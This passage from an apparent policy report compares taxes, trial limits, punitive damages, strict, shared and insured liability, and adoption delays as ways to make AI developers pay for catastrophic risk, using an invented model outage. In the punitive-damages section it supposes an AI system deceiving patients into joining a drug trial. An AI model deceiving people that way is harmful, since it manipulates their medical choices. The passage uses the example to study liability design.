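| Keep a backup system for clients, which halves the average loss | $300 million | $100 million | $550 million | Depends on the tail |
| Run a second, separate model, which halves the average loss | $700 million | $100 million | $550 million | Reject it in both cases |
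| Withdraw the model | $3 billion in lost benefits | $200 million | $1.1 billion | Keep the model in both cases |

For a precaution that halves the expected cost, the tail changes the decision only if the precaution costs between $100 million and $550 million a year. The backup system, at $300 million, is in that range. If the government charges the developer $1.1 billion when the true expected cost is $200 million, the developer will spend $300 million on backups that save society $100 million, a waste of $200 million a year. If the government charges $200 million when the true expected cost is $1.1 billion, the developer will skip the backups and society will lose a net $250 million a year.

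The charge has these effects only if the government lowers it when the developer takes a precaution. A fixed bill of $200 million would give the developer no reason to test its updates more carefully. A high charge can also lead a developer to withdraw a useful product. Suppose the developer keeps $500 million of the model's $3 billion yearly value as profit. It would pay a charge of $200 million, but at $1.1 billion it would withdraw the model unless it could raise its prices. Society would then lose a net $1.9 billion a year, even if $1.1 billion was the correct expected cost.

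### Charging before the harm or after it

To levy a charge in advance, the government must estimate both how often outages occur and the average loss from each. It needs neither estimate to charge for actual harm, because officials can wait for an outage and count the damage. A developer that could pay the full bill and agreed with the government about the risk would expect to pay an average of $200 million a year under either charge.

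*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer and a regulator who disagree about how harmful an AI system is likely to be. The developer can release the system to everyone or first try it on a limited group of users. A larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is. After the trial, the developer expands the release or withdraws the system. Developers are generally more optimistic than the regulator, and only they know how optimistic they are.

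A tax on actual harm fails because an optimistic developer expects to pay little. In the invented case, suppose the developer puts the outage's frequency at 0.4% instead of 2%. It would expect to pay $40 million a year in tax, so the $50 million precaution, which halves the frequency, would save it only $20 million. It would reject the precaution, although the regulator values it at $100 million.

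A tax on expected harm can use the regulator's own estimate, so the developer's optimism about harm to others no longer lowers its tax. But an optimistic developer still overestimates the chance that trial results will justify a full release, so it tries the system on too many people. The regulator could correct for this if it knew the developer's beliefs, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic if asked, because pessimists would pay less. A single tax rate can only suit developers on average, so some would still run trials of the wrong size.

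Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose limits on numbers of users in place of taxes:

1. The regulator allows a full release if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm. Otherwise, it allows only a trial and sets the maximum number of users.
2. After the trial, the regulator uses the results to approve a full release or order the developer to withdraw the system.

Every developer that is more optimistic than the regulator would like a larger trial than the limit allows, so they all run the largest trial allowed. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know what they believe.

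The regulator still needs its own estimate, and the best trial size is sensitive to it. Suppose a trial of 1,000 of the 4,000 client firms would be certain to reveal the harm, and a smaller trial's chance of revealing it is proportional to the square root of the trial's size. If the expected later gain per firm is a quarter of the expected net harm per firm during the trial, and both periods count equally, the formula gives a trial of 250 firms. If the regulator doubles its estimate of the net harm but not of the later gain, the trial shrinks to about 60 firms.

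The result is also optimal only according to the regulator's beliefs, which the model uses to measure welfare. A regulator that was badly wrong about the harm would enforce the wrong limit on everyone. A trial also reveals some harms much better than others. With 250 firms, the developer might discover that the AI gives dangerous medical advice, but not what happens when 4,000 firms lose access to it at once.

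Regulators already use similar trials. In 2015 Britain introduced *regulatory sandboxes*, in which firms test products on a limited number of users, and more than 50 financial regulators have since adopted them. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict the first release of Claude Mythos. But in their model a trial has no value if the release can't be undone, so the regulator has to decide from its initial estimate alone.

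Other economists reach different conclusions. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo find that combining a fixed tax on risky research with a strict limit on experiments gives the best worst-case guarantee when a regulator doesn't know how a developer learns. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans finds that liability after the harm often works better than restrictions beforehand. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that charges on actual harm work well when developers know much more than regulators and disagree with them little. Those conditions may hold for ordinary software faults, but disagreement about AI catastrophes is too wide to assume them there.

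### Whether an AI tax is workable

Nobody can directly measure the risk of an outage, so a government would have to tax a substitute such as computing power, electricity or *tokens* (the pieces of text that a language model processes). Faivre and Cen warn that a poor substitute taxes some harmful activity too little and some useful activity too much. For example, a tax of $50,000 per client would raise $200 million a year from 4,000 clients. The developer could lower its bill by serving fewer firms, but not by testing its updates. A tax credit for careful testing would help, but officials would have to define careful testing and catch developers who faked it.

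Faivre and Cen still think taxes have practical advantages. Companies already file returns, and governments audit them. The US Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority, while many other bills need more votes to overcome a filibuster. Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use. Electricity is easy to measure, but it is hard to tell how much of it goes to AI rather than other computing, and a company can move its computing to a place with lower taxes.

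Customers may end up paying the tax. A critic in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* raises this objection and would prefer to extend value-added tax to more digital services. Faivre and Cen reply that corrective taxes often work by raising prices, which reduces demand for the harmful activity. This reply is weaker for the outage, where the aim is better testing rather than less use.

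They also answer critics who say that nobody knows the external cost. A government can deliberately set a low rate and still raise money for oversight or for people whom AI has harmed. This argument justifies a tax meant to raise revenue, but not one meant to change behavior. At a quarter of the right rate, the tax would be $50 million a year. Halving the frequency of the outage would then save the developer only $25 million, so it would pay the tax and skip the $50 million precaution.

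### Losses larger than the developer's assets

A charge on actual harm also fails if the developer is *judgment-proof*, meaning it can't pay the charge. If the developer has only $3 billion in assets, the outage costs its shareholders an expected $60 million a year (see Section 6). Halving the frequency would save them $30 million a year, but the precaution costs $50 million. It would pay for itself only if the developer had more than $5 billion in assets.

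The tail index makes no difference to these shareholders because every outage in the model costs at least $5 billion and bankrupts the developer, whether the average cost is $10 billion or $55 billion. Better evidence about extreme losses would change the expected cost to society but give the developer no new reason to prevent them.

A yearly charge avoids this problem as long as the developer can afford it. Guerreiro and colleagues study a version of their model in which a tax can't exceed the developer's revenue. In that version, a tax on actual harm fails even when everyone agrees about the risk. A tax on expected harm leads to the right decision on the final release but the wrong trial size, while direct limits on the number of users still work.

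### Charging the uninsurable risk to smaller harms

A developer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe can still pay for small failures, some of which have the same causes as a catastrophe would. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* proposes using lawsuits over these small failures to make developers pay for catastrophic risk in advance, through punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's own loss). For example, an AI system might deceive patients into joining a drug trial. The patients' injuries are limited, but a system that deceives people might have done something far worse.

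His formula for the punitive damages in one case is

S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

N is the expected harm that the developer could never pay for. C_P is the plaintiff's own loss, and C_T is the total expected harm for which courts can make the developer pay. The last fraction measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected to the catastrophe. E_P is 1 if precautions that halved the chance of this injury would also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they would reduce that risk by only 10%. E_A is the average across all the injuries that courts can compensate.

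In the invented case, the average outage costs $7 billion more than the developer's assets, so N is 2% of that, or $140 million a year. Suppose smaller failures cause $70 million of compensable harm a year on average, and one client sues over a loss of $7 million. If the client's injury has an average connection to the outage, the punitive damages are

$140 million × ($7 million ÷ $70 million) × 1 = $14 million

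If the failure was a billing error with a fifth of the average connection, they are $2.8 million.

Over all such cases, the developer would expect to pay $140 million a year in punitive damages on top of the $60 million it already expects to lose in an outage, for a total of $200 million, the full expected cost of the outage. The $50 million precaution would then save the developer $100 million, so it would be worth buying. The developer couldn't escape these damages by preventing only the small failures, unless it prevented all of them, because the same N would be divided among fewer cases.

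The formula depends on numbers that no court has had to estimate before. For N, Weil suggests testing whether an AI model could cause a catastrophe by each listed route and how likely it would be to do so. Multiplying each route's probabilities by the harm and adding the results gives a minimum, since the tests leave out routes nobody has listed. The estimate must also reflect what the developer knew or should have known at release, not what the injury later revealed. Weil accepts that there may be no single correct value and would let juries choose within a reasonable range.

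That range could be very wide. If the tail index of the outage is 1.1, N is $1.04 billion and the punitive damages for the same $7 million loss rise from $14 million to $104 million. Weil's example is an AI system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. At $10 million for each of 8 billion lives, N would be $80 billion, but if the chance were one in a billion, N would be $80 million. No existing test can distinguish those two probabilities, and an $80 billion bill would make many developers judgment-proof again.

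The connection between small and large harms is just as hard to measure. An expert would have to estimate how much a precaution against one client's loss would reduce the chance of an outage that has never happened. Planting faults in trial versions of the model could help with this estimate, but no similar experiment exists for extinction.

### Strict, shared and insured liability

Some proposals would base the payment on the actual damage. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, would make frontier developers *strictly liable* for catastrophes. Victims would have to show that the AI model caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless or the model defective. The bill would apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The harm would have to include at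 least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure.

The hypothetical outage qualifies because it kills 300 people. If nobody died, it would be less clear whether the outage qualifies, because $7 billion of lost business may not count as property damage. Strict liability doesn't require an estimate of frequency or of the tail, since a court only has to count actual losses. Plaintiffs can win more easily under strict liability, but they still can't collect $10 billion from a developer that has only $3 billion.

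*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a frontier developer can't pay for all the harm it is responsible for, the other frontier developers pay the rest. Each would owe a share based on its riskiness, which a regulator might approximate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The plan resembles the funds through which American insurers cover a failed insurer's policies.

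Suppose there are four other developers, all equally risky. After a $10 billion outage, the responsible developer would pay $3 billion and the others $1.75 billion each. Halving the frequency would save the other four a combined $70 million a year, so they would have reason to pay for the $50 million precaution if the responsible developer refused. Friedman hopes this incentive would lead developers to monitor one another and share safety tools. But each would save only $17.5 million, so they might leave the job to each other.

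A developer might also take more risks if its competitors had to pay for the results. Friedman would limit this by making the developer spend all its own assets first, though he would consider exceptions for a firm whose failure might make the world less safe. The plan requires an estimate of how risky each developer is relative to the others, but not of the expected cost. However, computing power and revenue don't show how carefully a developer tests its updates. The shared money can also run out. At a tail index of 1.1, the average unpaid loss is $52 billion, or $13 billion for each of the four developers.

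Compulsory insurance is another way to make money available. American nuclear operators must carry liability insurance, and all contribute if an accident costs more than the operator's policy covers. Trout (2025) recommends in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that a few major AI developers insure their catastrophic risks with a specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. He would bar developers from using their own subsidiaries as the insurer. He expects insurance to reduce harm only if the insurer's monitoring outweighs the temptation for insured developers to take less care.

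Insurers need a figure in advance to set a premium, and a limit on coverage makes that easier. If the law required $10 billion of coverage, the expected claims would be $150 million a year at a tail index of 2 and $167 million at 1.1. Under this limit, the tail index has little effect on the premium, but the expected loss above the limit is $50 million a year at an index of 2 and $933 million at 1.1.

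| Rule | Estimate needed in advance | Who bears losses beyond the developer's assets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | None | Victims |
| Shared liability | Relative riskiness of each developer | Other developers, until their assets run out |
| Compulsory insurance | Frequency, and losses up to the limit | The insurer up to the limit, then victims |
| Weil's punitive damages | Expected uninsurable harm and its connection to smaller harms | Victims, although the developer has paid for the risk |

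These rules can also work together. Friedman points out that shared liability could begin where insurance coverage ends, and shared liability needs some other law to make the first developer liable. Strict liability could provide that law. Combining all three would make more money available to pay a claim, but the insurer would still need an estimate of how often harms occur.

### How fast to permit adoption

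A regulator can also control how quickly a technology spreads. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster but might turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some industries won't be able to switch back, and the damage continues as long as they use the new technology. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so waiting has value.

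The best policy has a *damage threshold*. An industry should adopt the new technology only if the yearly damage after a disaster would be below L times what the industry produces with it. When the new technology suits every industry equally well, the threshold in simplified notation is

L = 1 + (ρ − g) × [(1 − r) ÷ (p × a × s) − r ÷ (ρ − h)]

Here r is the quality of the old technology relative to the new one, p is the chance that a disaster is coming, a is the yearly chance that it arrives if so, and s is the chance that an industry can't switch back. ρ is the discount rate, and g and h are the growth rates of the new and old technologies. The threshold rises as the new technology improves relative to the old one and as people worry less about a disaster. Industries with small possible damages therefore adopt first.

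Acemoglu and Lensman work through an example in which possible damages range from one to five times an industry's output. They start with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and assume that, if it is, it will arrive after 20 years on average. They also assume that half of industries can't switch back to the old technology, that the old technology grows by 2% a year, and that the discount rate is 4%. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the following path.

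| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | Threshold and share of industries adopting, new technology grows 2.6% a year | Threshold and share adopting, 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 1.1 (3%) | 1.2 (5%) |
| 30 | 5% | 2.2 (29%) | 1.6 (14%) |
| 40 | 3% | 4.1 (78%) | 2.2 (30%) |
| 50 | 2% | Above 5 (100%) | 3.3 (58%) |
| 60 | 1% | Above 5 (100%) | Above 5 (100%) |

After the first few decades, adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster. The damage from a disaster grows with the technology's abilities, so a faster-improving technology could do more harm to industries that can't give it up. A few years' delay also loses less when improvement is faster, because most of the benefits come later. But if the possible damage is smaller than the industry's output, faster improvement justifies faster adoption. A regulator therefore has to know at least which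 case it faces. If the damage is uncertain, any chance that it is large lengthens the best delay, even when the expected damage is small.

The timing of adoption is sensitive to the initial guess about the probability of disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman chose 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters. Starting from 10% instead brings full adoption forward from about 43 years to about 32 in the slower-growth case. Using the higher guess would delay better technology in some industries by about a decade if 10% was correct, but the lower guess would expose them to a disaster they couldn't undo if the probability was really 20%.

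Without regulation, companies would adopt the new technology too soon, because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on each industry could correct that, but its size depends heavily on uncertain growth rates. Suppose the damage would be three times an industry's output and its firms would bear a third of it. The tax would start at about 70% of the industry's output if the new technology grew by 2.6% a year, and at five times the industry's output if it grew by 3.8%.

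Permits need a less precise estimate of harm than taxes do. To decide which industries may adopt the technology first, a regulator has to rank them by possible harm, which is easier than putting a dollar figure on each. The regulator could then let low-damage industries use the technology freely and bar the others until it seemed safer. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some policy of this kind always improves on no regulation when companies bear only part of the damage. Such a policy can also correct the order of adoption, which a uniform tax can't. Social media companies, for example, might profit from AI-generated disinformation that damages democracy, so they would adopt early even though it would be better for society if they waited.

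The case for delay weakens if people learn about the harms only by using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence arrives at the same rate no matter how many industries adopt the technology. Gans (2024) assumes that adoption produces the evidence. According to Guerreiro and colleagues' summary, he finds that this can justify faster adoption when adoption can be reversed.

The hypothetical outage is closer to the reversible case, because it lasts three days and clients can leave the developer afterwards. Acemoglu and Lensman's reason for delay would apply if hospitals and pharmacies had dismissed the staff who knew how to work without the model. A regulator could respond by allowing wide use only at firms that keep a way to operate without the model, and it would not need to estimate the tail to do so.
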